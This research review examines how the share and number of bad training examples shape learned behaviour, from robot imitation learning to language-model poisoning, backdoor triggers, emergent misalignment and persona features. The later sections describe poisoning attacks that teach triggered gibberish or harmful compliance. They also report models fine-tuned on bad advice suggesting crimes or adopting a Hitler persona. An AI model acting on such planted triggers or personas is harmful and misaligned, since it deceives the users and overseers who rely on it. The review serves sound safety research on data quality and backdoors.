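Suppose a robot arm has to get past a post. A share p of the operators pass 10 centimeters to the right of it, and the rest pass 10 centimeters to the left. If the policy always outputs the same position a, counting right as positive, its average squared error is

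p(a − 10)² + (1 − p)(a + 10)²

The error is smallest at a = 20p − 10. If half the operators go each way, a is 0 and the arm hits the post. If 10 percent go right, the arm passes 8 centimeters to the left, which may or may not be enough to clear the post. The robot never takes the minority's route, but that route shifts every movement the robot makes, so "dilute", "preserve" and "amplify" don't describe the effect well.

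In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a surgical robot, using demonstrations of two ways to grasp tissue. A policy that averaged the two never succeeded, and the same kind of policy failed every time on four simulated navigation tasks.

Other policies avoid averaging by learning a probability distribution with several peaks, or *modes*, and picking a movement from it. Ideally, such a policy goes right with probability p, the same proportion as in the pool. But a robot can succeed without using every mode. One policy settled on a single way of grasping the tissue and still succeeded 85 percent of the time. Settling on one mode would eliminate a harmful technique if the robot settled on the safe one, but otherwise the robot would use the harmful technique every time.

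A policy can learn several ways to do a task and still fail often. On two navigation tasks with 16 possible routes, policies learned nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37 to 52 percent of the time. Datres and colleagues link some of these failures to policies whose output changes too smoothly, so that they sometimes pick a movement between two valid routes.

Averaging causes trouble only where operators disagree, and in standard tests they seldom do. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues compared policies on 28 common benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising* (2025). Policies trained on squared error did about as well as those that can learn several modes, except on a few tasks that require high precision. On one pushing task, replacing a randomly picked movement with the average of 64 lowered success only from 97 to 95 percent. Datres and colleagues estimate that five such benchmarks have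 1.0 to 1.2 modes per situation, compared with about 2.3 for tissue grasping over the same length of movement.

### Two better operators and two worse ones

Guo and colleagues measured how differences in operators' skill affect what robots learn, using demonstrations from robomimic, a public collection. The two simulated tasks were fitting a nut over a rod (Square) and moving a can from one bin to another (Can). For each task, two experienced operators, labeled "Better" in robomimic, and two inexperienced ones, labeled "Worse", had each recorded 50 demonstrations. Guo and colleagues trained policies on up to 100 demonstrations, varied the share from the Worse operators, and ran every policy from the same 100 starting positions.

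They express the difference in skill as a *data multiple*, which is how many times as many demonstrations a training set needs to match the success of an all-Better set. On Square, with a 25-second limit, an all-Worse set had a multiple of 1.55, so it took about 62 Worse demonstrations to match 40 Better ones. With a 100-second limit, the multiple fell to 1.11.

So slowness explains most of the difference on Square. The Worse operators' demonstrations lasted almost twice as long, and policies trained on them were slow too. On Can, the multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the difference there had some other cause.

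To judge the mixed sets, Guo and colleagues calculated an *additive prediction*, which assumes that a demonstration is worth as much in a mixed set as in a set from its own group. At 25 seconds on Square, a Worse demonstration is worth about 0.65 of a Better one (1/1.55). The average demonstration in a half-and-half set should then be worth 0.82, so the set should need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as an all-Better set (1/0.82).

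It needed about 1.37 times as many, 13 percent more than predicted (uncertainty range 6 to 21 percent). The excess was 13 or 14 percent at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so slowness doesn't explain it. On Can, the excess was 9 percent.

With 100 demonstrations, the policies succeeded on Square at these rates:

| Training set | Within 25 seconds | Within 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| All Better | 55% | 57% |
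| Half Better, half Worse | 38% | 47% |
| All Worse | 35% | 52% |

Given 100 seconds, a robot taught by two good teachers and two bad ones did 5 percentage points worse than a robot taught by only the bad ones, with an uncertainty range of 1 to 9 points. With 24 demonstrations, the two were practically tied.

### Why the errors didn't cancel

The mixed set needed more demonstrations than the additive prediction, whereas it would have needed fewer if the operators' errors had canceled out. The excess may have arisen because the Worse operators' longer recordings supplied about two thirds of the training material. But when Guo and colleagues retrained the policies with every demonstration drawn equally often, the excess was still 14 percent. The policies could also represent up to five modes, so they did not have to average them.

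Differences between operators seem to matter even when both are skilled. With 40 demonstrations, policies trained on one Better operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of policies trained on both. Guo and colleagues note that their results fit an earlier proposal that operators who work at different speeds make different movements in the same situation, which gives the policy conflicting examples.

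Chess models could outplay their teachers because players tend to agree on good moves but make different blunders. Good robot operators, however, may move differently from each other, and a policy that starts with one operator's technique and continues with another's may fail even if both techniques are sound. An even split between groups also gives a learner no majority to follow. The robot result is therefore evidence against the idea that pooling demonstrations automatically cancels errors, but it doesn't show that a vote would fail where most teachers agree.

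The Worse demonstrations were still useful. Adding 40 of them to 40 Better ones improved the rate of success within 25 seconds by as much as adding about 18 Better ones would have. If they had been as useful as they were in an all-Worse set, they would have matched about 26 Better ones.

Regrasping (taking hold of the nut more than once) gives some indication of whether a robot picked up a particular bad habit, which success rates don't show. It occurred in 19 percent of the Worse demonstrations and 2 percent of the Better ones, which averages to about 10 percent in an evenly mixed pool. Policies trained on 100 mixed demonstrations regrasped in 22 percent of attempts, roughly double the pool's rate.

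That is amplification numerically, but training did not necessarily favor the clumsy operators. Policies trained only on Better demonstrations regrasped in 9 percent of attempts, also more often than their teachers did. Robots make mistakes of their own, and their failed attempts ran for the full 100 seconds, which left more time for fumbling.

### Working out whom to trust

A developer who knows which operators are reliable can give their recordings more weight. When the developer doesn't know, some methods assume that most demonstrations are good, which fails when the good ones are a minority. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a method that relies on differences between demonstrators instead.

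The method assumes that all demonstrators draw on the same two sources of movements, one good and one poor, in different and unknown proportions. It starts with a random guess at each demonstrator's share of good movements. Then it repeats two steps:

1. It trains a classifier to predict who made each movement. Good movements come more often from skilled demonstrators, so a formula can convert these predictions into a score for how likely a movement is to be good.
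2. It counts how many of each demonstrator's movements score above one half, and uses that fraction as the new estimate of the demonstrator's share.

These steps sort movements into two kinds but can't determine which kind is good, because swapping the labels would fit the data equally well. A person has to decide which is good by checking a few examples, and in the tests one example worked about as well as five. In a second stage, the robot practices with the scores as its reward, while the software keeps correcting those scores.

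Pan, Lu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that walk, run or swim, each with six simulated demonstrators. When the demonstrators' shares of good movements ranged from 10 to 90 percent, the first stage classified more than 99.9 percent of movements correctly. When the shares ranged only from 5 to 15 percent, 43 to 79 percent of the movements it classified as good were actually good.

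Good movements were scarce, and the demonstrators had also become hard to tell apart, which added to the difficulty. In the first test, a poor movement had a 30 percent chance of coming from the worst demonstrator and a 3 percent chance of coming from the best. In the second, the chances were 18 and 16 percent, so knowing who made a movement revealed little about its quality.

The second stage undid most of the damage, raising the figure to between 88 and almost 100 percent. A four-legged robot called Ant then scored 5,932, compared with 1,473 for plain behavior cloning and 2 for a method that assumes most demonstrations are good. The policy that supplied the good movements scored 6,766.

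But the researchers had set the software to treat 10 percent of the data as good, which was the true average share of good movements. When they raised the setting to 20 percent, Ant's score fell to 1,757. A developer with a real pool of data would have to estimate the share.

A related method works on language models. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice answers from people of uneven reliability. Training estimates a reliability r for each person along with the model's own parameters. If a question has K options and the model gives an option probability q, the method takes the chance that this person chooses it to be

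rq + (1 − r)/K

At r = 1, this is ordinary training. At r = 0, the formula no longer depends on q, so the model learns nothing from the person's answers.

In one test, three simulated annotators shared the work. One was right 90 percent of the time, and the other two were right only 10 percent of the time. Over five sets of questions, the largest model averaged 64.4 percent correct with this method and 47.1 percent with ordinary training. A model trained only on correct answers reached 70.7 percent.

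The gap was most striking on questions with two options, where someone who is wrong 90 percent of the time is consistently giving the opposite answer rather than guessing. Ordinary training learned from the two wrong annotators and scored 26 percent, while the new method scored 76 percent.

The formula alone can't explain that success. In the ideal case, learning the right answers and relying on the one good annotator gives an average cross-entropy of 0.57, but learning the wrong answers and relying on the other two fits better, at 0.45. The model probably avoided the wrong solution because it had already learned many of the answers before fine-tuning. When unreliable teachers agree with one another and outnumber the good ones, a learner needs some other source of information to identify the good ones.

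Both methods also require information about who produced each example. The company with 100 contractors has that information, and could easily distinguish ten contractors who always recommend the shortcut from ninety who never do. The information is missing for a pool of anonymous web pages.

### Learning from labeled mistakes

A robot can learn what to avoid from bad demonstrations if someone has already identified them. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) train a policy to stay close to good demonstrations and away from bad ones. This is difficult because good and bad demonstrations have much in common. A reckless electrician still holds the screwdriver correctly, so a robot that avoided everything in the bad recordings would also avoid the movements needed to remove a screw.

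Their method compares how common each action is in three sets of data. Let g be how many times as common an action is in the good demonstrations as in the general pool, and b the same figure for the bad demonstrations. A number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the bad demonstrations count. In training, each action has the weight

(g / b^α)^(1/(1 − α))

At α = 0.5, the weight is g²/b. An action twice as common as usual in both sets gets a weight of 2, so the robot still learns it. An action twice as common as usual in the bad set but at its usual frequency in the good set gets a weight of 0.5. Keeping α below 1 makes the good demonstrations count for more than the bad ones, which also keeps the training problem mathematically manageable.

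For the walking and running tasks, Hoang and colleagues supplied one good recording, ten bad ones, and a large unlabeled pool with 30 expert recordings in it. They built the data for tasks with a robotic hand and in a simulated kitchen in a similar way. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance, these were the averages over 18 datasets:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
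| Plain cloning of the unlabeled pool | 26.4 |
| The new method without bad demonstrations | 78.8 |
| The new method with bad demonstrations | 94.1 |
| A simple adaptation of an older method, with bad demonstrations | 9.2 |

Labeled mistakes can therefore help, but only if the method is designed to use them. In a separate test, the new method still performed well with a single bad recording. But it requires people to label the good and bad examples correctly, which is hardest for harms they fail to notice.

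### Clumsy teachers and malicious ones

Most of these studies are about skill. Robomimic's "Worse" operators were trying to place the nut on the rod, and a robot that copied them was slow or dropped things. An operator who wanted to cause harm, by contrast, might be fast, precise and consistent.

*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) draws this distinction explicitly and limits its method to honest mistakes. The method ranks demonstrations by smoothness, since beginners tend to overshoot and correct themselves. Five older adults demonstrated how to open a microwave with a robot arm, and the researchers fine-tuned a separate policy for each person. Dropping the least smooth 40 percent of the recordings raised average success from 15 to 38 percent. But the ranking doesn't measure what a movement accomplishes, so a smooth demonstration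 of something dangerous would pass the filter.

Half of a pool is also much more than a rare minority. The smallest share that Guo and colleagues mixed in was 25 percent, where the excess was about 5 percent and may have been zero. In a set of 100 demonstrations, a 1 percent minority is a single recording, so an experiment of this size can't separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of their number. Experiments that mix harmful text into good text can use far larger pools and vary share and number independently.

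## How much harmful data it takes to change a model

Hiring 9,900 more careful contractors would make the company's ten reckless answers a smaller share of the pool without removing any of them. Whether that helps depends on which matters, the share of reckless answers or their number, and the results of experiments with text at first seem to conflict. In some, a fixed number of bad examples changes a model no matter how much clean text the researchers add, while in others, bad text has almost no effect until it makes up a large share of the pool.

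### A fixed number of documents

The best evidence that the number of harmful documents matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 language models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of ordinary text. Larger models generally got more text, at the common rate of 20 tokens per parameter. To this text they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

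At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach the model the triggered behavior, while 100 were generally too few. At the standard rate, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, less than a twentieth of the share. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller model sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. According to charts published by Anthropic, which collaborated on the study, models with 600 million parameters began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, however much clean text they were trained on. Models with 7 or 13 billion parameters needed slightly fewer, about 100 to 125.

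The pattern also held in fine-tuning. In one experiment, the trigger made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Souly and colleagues increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the model learned the behavior.

The trigger phrase appeared only in poisoned documents, and gibberish always followed it. A model that matches its pool should therefore produce gibberish after the trigger nearly every time, whether the rest of the pool contains a billion tokens or a trillion. A model that does this is preserving the behavior's frequency in that context, not amplifying it, even though the behavior makes up only 0.00016 percent of the whole pool. The experiment also shows how few documents a model needs to learn that the trigger marks a separate context.

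That number probably depends on the behavior, and producing gibberish is a very simple one. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found that no model learned a more complex triggered behavior from fewer than 750 examples, whatever their share of the training data, although the share affected whether the behavior appeared only with its trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied another, more harmful behavior and found that the attack's success rate rose with model size and stayed above zero when poisoned text was only 0.0005 percent of the pretraining data.

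Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 58 times as many tokens as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study.

### A share too small to learn

In other experiments, models failed to learn material they had seen thousands of times. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) created biographies of fictional people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They trained models on a mixture of these biographies and ordinary web text, then tested how many of the facts the models could complete. The *mixing ratio* is the share of the training text that comes from the biographies.

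A model with 70 million parameters, trained on data that included 320,000 biographies, learned almost nothing from them at mixing ratios up to 25 percent. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30 percent. For a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at a mixing ratio of 30 percent and jumped to 80 percent at a ratio of 40 percent.

More training barely helped below these critical ratios. At a ratio of 20 percent, Gu and colleagues extended training until the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both still scored near zero. This suggests that learning depends on more than the number of examples.

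Gu and colleagues explain this by the limited amount of information a model can store. They compare training to packing a knapsack, where each item has to earn its space. Suppose a fact comes up with frequency f in the training text. Storing one bit of information about it lowers the model's average prediction error by f bits. The same space could instead hold something useful for predicting web text. If a model with capacity M has an error on web text of

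C + A / M^α

then one more bit of capacity lowers that error by about Aα / M^(α+1). Here C, A and α are constants that can be estimated from experiments. Web text makes up only 1 − r of the pool, where r is the mixing ratio, so the fact is worth storing when

f > (1 − r) · Aα / M^(α+1)

Accuracy jumped because all the biographies were equally common, so they crossed this threshold at about the same ratio. When their frequency varied, models learned only the common ones.

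The formula also predicts that the threshold frequency falls in proportion to 1/M^(α+1), where M is model size. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from using more capacity on that text, and rarer facts become worth storing. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.28 from errors on web text, which gives an exponent of 1.28, fairly close to the 1.15 they measured. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

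The theory also implies that discarding biographies can increase the number a model learns, and Gu and colleagues confirmed this. With all 1.28 million biographies, the larger model's accuracy was near zero. When they kept only half of the biographies but left the mixing ratio unchanged, each remaining one appeared twice as often, and accuracy rose to 37 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, accuracy stayed near zero.

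The same could be true of harmful material. If ten reckless contractors all recommend the same shortcut, each answer makes the model more likely to learn it. If they instead describe thousands of unrelated dangerous tricks, a small model may learn none of them. Filtering out half of the tricks could then make the model more likely to learn the rest if the developer repeats the contractors' remaining answers to replace the removed data.

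### Why 250 documents were above the threshold

One model failed to learn from 20 percent of its training text, while another learned from 0.00016 percent. Differences in how often the relevant text appeared and in model size may explain this. The 20 percent was divided among 320,000 people, so any given biography appeared only about once in 170 million tokens of the 70-million-parameter model's training. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, a poisoned document appeared about once in 48 million tokens for the smallest model and once in a billion for the largest, but the largest was about 186 times the size of the 70-million-parameter model.

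Gu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the threshold in these larger models. Their model with 70 million parameters began learning the biographies when each appeared about once in 115 million tokens. With the measured exponent, the threshold would be about once in 1.4 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and once in 47 billion for one with 13 billion. At those rates, each biography would appear about nine times in the standard training text for the 600-million-parameter model and six times in that for the 13-billion-parameter model.

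One hundred poisoned documents would therefore have been worth storing, yet they had no effect. The models probably had enough capacity but too few examples to learn from. This estimate extends a result about facts to a behavior, and to models much larger than those used to find the threshold, so only its rough size is meaningful. But it suggests two separate requirements. A behavior must be common enough to be worth the space, which Gu and colleagues' biographies were not, and the model must see enough examples to learn it, which Souly and colleagues' 100 documents did not provide.

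The near-constant number may also be a coincidence of how developers scale their models. If the threshold frequency falls as 1/M^1.15 while the amount of text grows in proportion to M, the number of appearances needed would drop by only about 37 percent between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. This might help explain why larger models needed slightly fewer documents, but it can't explain why a fourfold change in clean text made so little difference to models of the same size.

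### From bad advice to a bad character

Fine-tuning on bad advice can change how a model behaves almost everywhere, a much broader change than producing gibberish after a trigger. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

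To find out why, Wang and colleagues examined the model with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components called *features*. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. Then they strengthened these features in the original model and weakened the most promising ones in the misbehaving models.

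Ten features had especially strong effects on misconduct. The strongest was most active on text such as quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a cartoonish villain, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm.

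Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on wrong medical answers makes a malicious character more active, which raises the probability of all the errors together instead of teaching the model each one separately. That character also has opinions about money, power and human beings, so the misconduct spreads to topics that aren't in the fine-tuning data.

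Two other results support this account. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, the models also developed broad misconduct. A reward is a number and carries much less information than a written answer, so it more likely strengthened something the model already had than taught it a new character. Some of these models also referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

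The account is still incomplete. Strengthening a feature can show that it is able to cause misconduct, but not that it is the only cause. Different kinds of bad advice activated different combinations of features, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how these combinations produce particular behaviors.

### How much bad advice is enough?

Wang and colleagues next mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Broad misconduct appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with computer code it appeared only when 75 percent of the answers were insecure. With 5 percent bad data, the models showed no misconduct when tested, but the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active in both cases.

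The early rise matters because a developer who only read the model's answers would conclude that 5 percent was harmless. The data had already changed something inside these models that accompanied misconduct at higher percentages, though this doesn't prove that they would misbehave in some other setting.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with GPT-4o, but their summaries contradict one another. In the abstract, they write that 10 to 25 percent incorrect data badly damages performance in the field but not moral behavior. In the results, they call the effect on both insignificant, and in the conclusion, they describe a dramatic loss of both at 10 percent. Their detailed figures are more useful. These are the results for obviously wrong answers about finance and law:

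| Bad answers in the training data | Dangerous answers about finance | Dangerous answers about law | Broad misconduct after finance training | Broad misconduct after legal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 87% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| 75% | 51% | 37% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 10% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When subtly wrong answers made up 90 percent of the data, they caused more broad misconduct (38.9 percent for finance and 46.5 percent for law), but they also caused none at 50 percent or below. Insecure code caused none at any share. The health results would allow the closest comparison with Wang and colleagues, but the table that should contain them repeats the finance figures.

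These figures support strong dilution, since few of the model's answers in the same field were dangerous even when half the training answers were bad. But Ouyang and colleagues tested at a temperature of 0, which could hide a harmful answer with a probability of 0.3 that many users would see at an ordinary temperature. GPT-4o also had substantial knowledge of finance and law before fine-tuning, which probably helped it answer correctly when the data was evenly split.

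Both experiments kept the total at 6,000 answers, so the number of bad answers rose with their share, and neither experiment can show which of the two mattered. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) offers a clue. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, only on bad career advice. With all 5,900 examples, the model gave misaligned answers about 45 percent of the time. A random 5 percent of the examples, or 295, had at least as large an effect.

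Wang and colleagues' 5 percent mixtures contained about the same number of bad answers, 300, along with 5,700 good ones, and produced no misconduct. The most likely reason is that the good answers suppressed it. But the two studies used different models, advice and graders, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Some bad examples matter more than others

Counting bad examples or calculating their share assumes that they all have the same effect. Paulo and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating how much each example contributed to misconduct. An example scored high if it pushed the model's parameters in a direction similar to the one that would make harmful answers more likely. To check the estimates, they removed examples with high or low scores and retrained the model.

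Removing a random 20 percent of the bad career advice barely changed the rate of misconduct. Removing the 20 percent with the highest scores lowered it from about 45 to 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent. The differences were larger when the model trained on only a few examples. Training on a selected 5 percent of the bad advice could lead to misconduct in up to 60 percent of answers, while training on a different 5 percent led to misconduct in only 20 percent of answers.

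Partially cleaning a badly contaminated dataset could therefore achieve nothing, or make matters worse if it removed mainly the weaker bad examples. But all the data in this experiment was bad. In a mostly clean dataset, removing even weak bad examples would also lower the share of bad data, which might outweigh this effect.

It's also hard to tell by reading which examples matter. Paulo and colleagues removed the advice that WildGuard, a program for detecting harmful text, rated most harmful, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but these traits explained only part of the difference, and the researchers say they have no convincing explanation for the rest.

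The ranking also varied from one model to another. For bad car advice, rankings from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. When the researchers retrained the same model from a different random start, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.85. Scores from one model were still somewhat useful for filtering another model's data, but usually less useful than the second model's own scores.

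The effect of a given number of bad examples therefore varies between models. Ten reckless answers might change one assistant more than fifty would change another, so a developer who tested one model couldn't safely assume the same limit for the next.

### Stories about villains

If malicious characters from pretraining cause broad misconduct, text about such characters might be dangerous in itself. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They found features like the toxic persona in each model family, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated those features most. The results included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

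The researchers turned this human writing into training data by adding a suitable question before each document and cleaning up the formatting. Models fine-tuned on 500 or 1,000 of these documents showed misconduct in at most 4.6 percent of their answers. The model with the highest rate also gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time, so the researchers don't count it as a clear success. Other models gave incoherent answers more than half the time without becoming much more malicious.

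In another version of the experiment, an AI model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on 1,000 of these pairs led to misconduct in up to 10.8 percent of answers, while only 5 percent were incoherent. Vetter and colleagues got higher rates of misconduct, 17 to 35 percent, from harmful medical, legal and security advice, but those datasets were more than five times as large.

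Both the subject of the synthetic pairs and the way they presented it seem to matter, so format and style don't fully explain the difference. Under the same training settings, misconduct in the largest Gemma model reached 4.0 percent when the AI model wrote pairs inspired by random web pages, and 10.4 percent when the pages were about villains and similar subjects.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link an existing character to the assistant's role rather than create a new one. A novel shows that villains exist, but it doesn't show the assistant acting like one, as a harmful answer to a user's question does. If this is right, developers shouldn't count every page about a villain as a harmful demonstration, because a novelist who writes a murderer's dialogue is demonstrating how to write fiction.

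However, the synthetic pairs differed from the human-written documents in two ways. They were direct answers to questions, and an AI model wrote them. Either difference could have caused the effect. Vetter and colleagues propose testing question-and-answer pairs written by people, which would also most closely match the contractors' answers. The human-written documents may also have failed partly because long web pages make poor training examples for an assistant, as the high rates of incoherence suggest.

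### When clean examples count as evidence

These results are consistent with each other if clean examples weaken some harmful behaviors but not others. A rule such as "produce gibberish after this phrase" applies only where the phrase appears, so training on clean text without the phrase barely weakens it. But a general tendency to give bad advice affects the answer to every question, so every good answer in the training data helps weaken it.

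This is an interpretation, and none of these experiments tests it directly. A simplified calculation shows how it could work. Imagine a learner that starts with some odds that a harmful explanation of its data is true, and updates those odds with each example. If each of n bad examples multiplies the odds by b, and each of m clean examples multiplies them by c, then

final odds = initial odds × bⁿ × cᵐ

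A clean document is equally likely whether the rule about gibberish is true or false, so c is 1. The number of clean documents then drops out of the formula, and only the number of poisoned ones matters. A minimum number of poisoned documents is still necessary, because such a strange rule starts with very low odds.

For a general disposition, c is below 1. Suppose a careful adviser gives a wrong answer 1 percent of the time and a malicious adviser gives one half the time. Each wrong answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 50 (0.50/0.01), and each right answer multiplies them by about 0.505 (0.50/0.99). The two effects balance when about 15 percent of answers are wrong. More data with the same share of wrong answers raises the odds of malice if that share is above 15 percent and lowers them if it is below.

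With these numbers, 300 wrong answers alone would make malice by far the better explanation, but adding 5,700 right answers would make the full set strong evidence against it. This matches the contrast between Paulo and colleagues' small dataset and Wang and colleagues' 5 percent mixture.

The balance point also depends on how often careful people make the same mistake. If careful programmers wrote insecure code 20 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the balance point would rise from 15 to 34 percent. That might be one reason insecure code had to make up more of the data than bad health advice did. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the weaker effect of code to the different way they generated those answers.

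The calculation wrongly predicts that 5 percent bad data should make a malicious character less likely. Wang and colleagues instead saw the toxic persona feature become more active. A real network can combine explanations. It can give a malicious character a small probability, or use it only for certain questions, while answering carefully everywhere else.

Evidence from pretraining also suggests that share matters when a harm has no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, randomly corrupted part of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the loss of quality was close to

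Cε^a

where C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. Halder and colleagues prove that a would generally equal 2 if the loss changed smoothly with the corrupted share, so that halving the share would reduce the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, and both a and C changed with model size and training time. The share alone therefore doesn't determine the damage, even for general quality. Random corruption is also very different from a consistent harmful tendency, so this supports the interpretation only indirectly.

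The company's 9,900 extra careful answers would compete with the reckless ones if both responded to the same requests, but not if the reckless answers were all about old houses and the extra answers never mentioned old houses.

A direct test would vary the numbers of good and bad answers independently while keeping the model, questions, grader and temperature the same. Researchers could mix 300 bad answers with 300 or 30,000 good ones, and 3,000 bad answers with 3,000 or 300,000 good ones. They would train the model on each mixture twice, once with a distinctive cue in every bad example and once without it. The model would also need to see each bad answer the same number of times in every run, so that repetition didn't affect the result.

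If the interpretation is right, bad answers without a cue should make misconduct common in models trained on either evenly split dataset and rare in models trained on either dataset with 1 percent bad answers, despite the tenfold difference in the number of bad answers. With a cue, 300 bad answers should have about the same effect among 300 good answers as among 30,000. Adding good answers that contain the cue should weaken the triggered behavior far more than adding the same number without it. The interpretation would be wrong if 300 bad answers without a cue caused as much misconduct among 30,000 good answers as among 300.

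## When clean data hides a harmful behavior instead of removing it

An attacker chooses a trigger on purpose. Anthropic counted its gibberish attack as a success only if the model behaved normally without the trigger phrase. But ordinary data can contain accidental triggers. If every reckless answer about light switches mentions an old house, adding thousands of careful answers about other houses could teach the assistant to be reckless only when an old house comes up.

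### Poison only in the fish

Dubiński and colleagues built their recipe data so that fish and poison always went together. Each training set had 6,000 recipes. Between 10 and 30 percent were fish dishes with a dangerous ingredient, such as crushed oleander leaves, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. After fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on these sets, the researchers asked the models eight questions unrelated to recipes, 100 times each. Every question had an ordinary version and one that mentioned fish or the sea.

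When 20 percent of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were harmful when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The model also matched the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test, so that test wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

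GPT-4.1 kept the two contexts apart less well. The paper's main text reports a misbehavior rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but the appendix shows GPT-4.1 misbehaving on several of these questions even when only 10 percent of the recipes were poisoned.

### Questions that look like code

In a second experiment, the harmful and harmless data had little in common. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the same eight questions in two ways, once as the standard test and once with an added instruction to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string. The added instruction made the prompt resemble the coding data.

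| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, code-like prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

On the standard test, GPT-4o's misconduct rate stayed below 0.4 percent and GPT-4.1's below 2.1 percent at every mixture up to 90 percent insecure code. With the code-like prompt, some misconduct remained even when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code.

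The averages hide odd results on individual questions. When a user offered to grant GPT-4o one wish, versions trained on a larger share of insecure code sometimes misbehaved less. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares to check that this wasn't chance, but they have no detailed explanation for it.

The main pattern also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from a different company, and when bad security advice replaced the code. With the security advice, the cue was a request to explain something "as if I'm a complete beginner", which many innocent users might write.

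Training on clean data afterward reduced misconduct more than mixing did, but did not eliminate it. GPT-4o learned from insecure code alone and then from 10,000 helpful conversations. Its misconduct rate fell almost to zero on the standard test and to 0.41 percent with the code-like prompt, about ten times the rate on the standard test. The original model's rate was zero.

### When the warning becomes the trigger

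Developers sometimes create such a cue on purpose. In *inoculation prompting*, they pair the bad training examples with an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They hope the model will connect the behavior with the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent.

This often works on standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that the connection between the instruction and the behavior can be much looser than developers intend. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with harmless data, under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but nearly always did with it. Many also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

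The effect was weaker when GPT-4.1 was trained on false trivia answers it had written itself. Repeating the training instruction then led to misconduct in 11.6 percent of answers, compared with 21.6 percent when another model had written the training answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also weakened the effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. Such reasoning may give the model an innocent explanation for a false answer, such as that the user is playing a game.

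### Clean data that strengthens the harm

In all these experiments, the bad data could do damage by itself, and clean data mostly limited where the damage appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where bad data did almost nothing until they added clean data.

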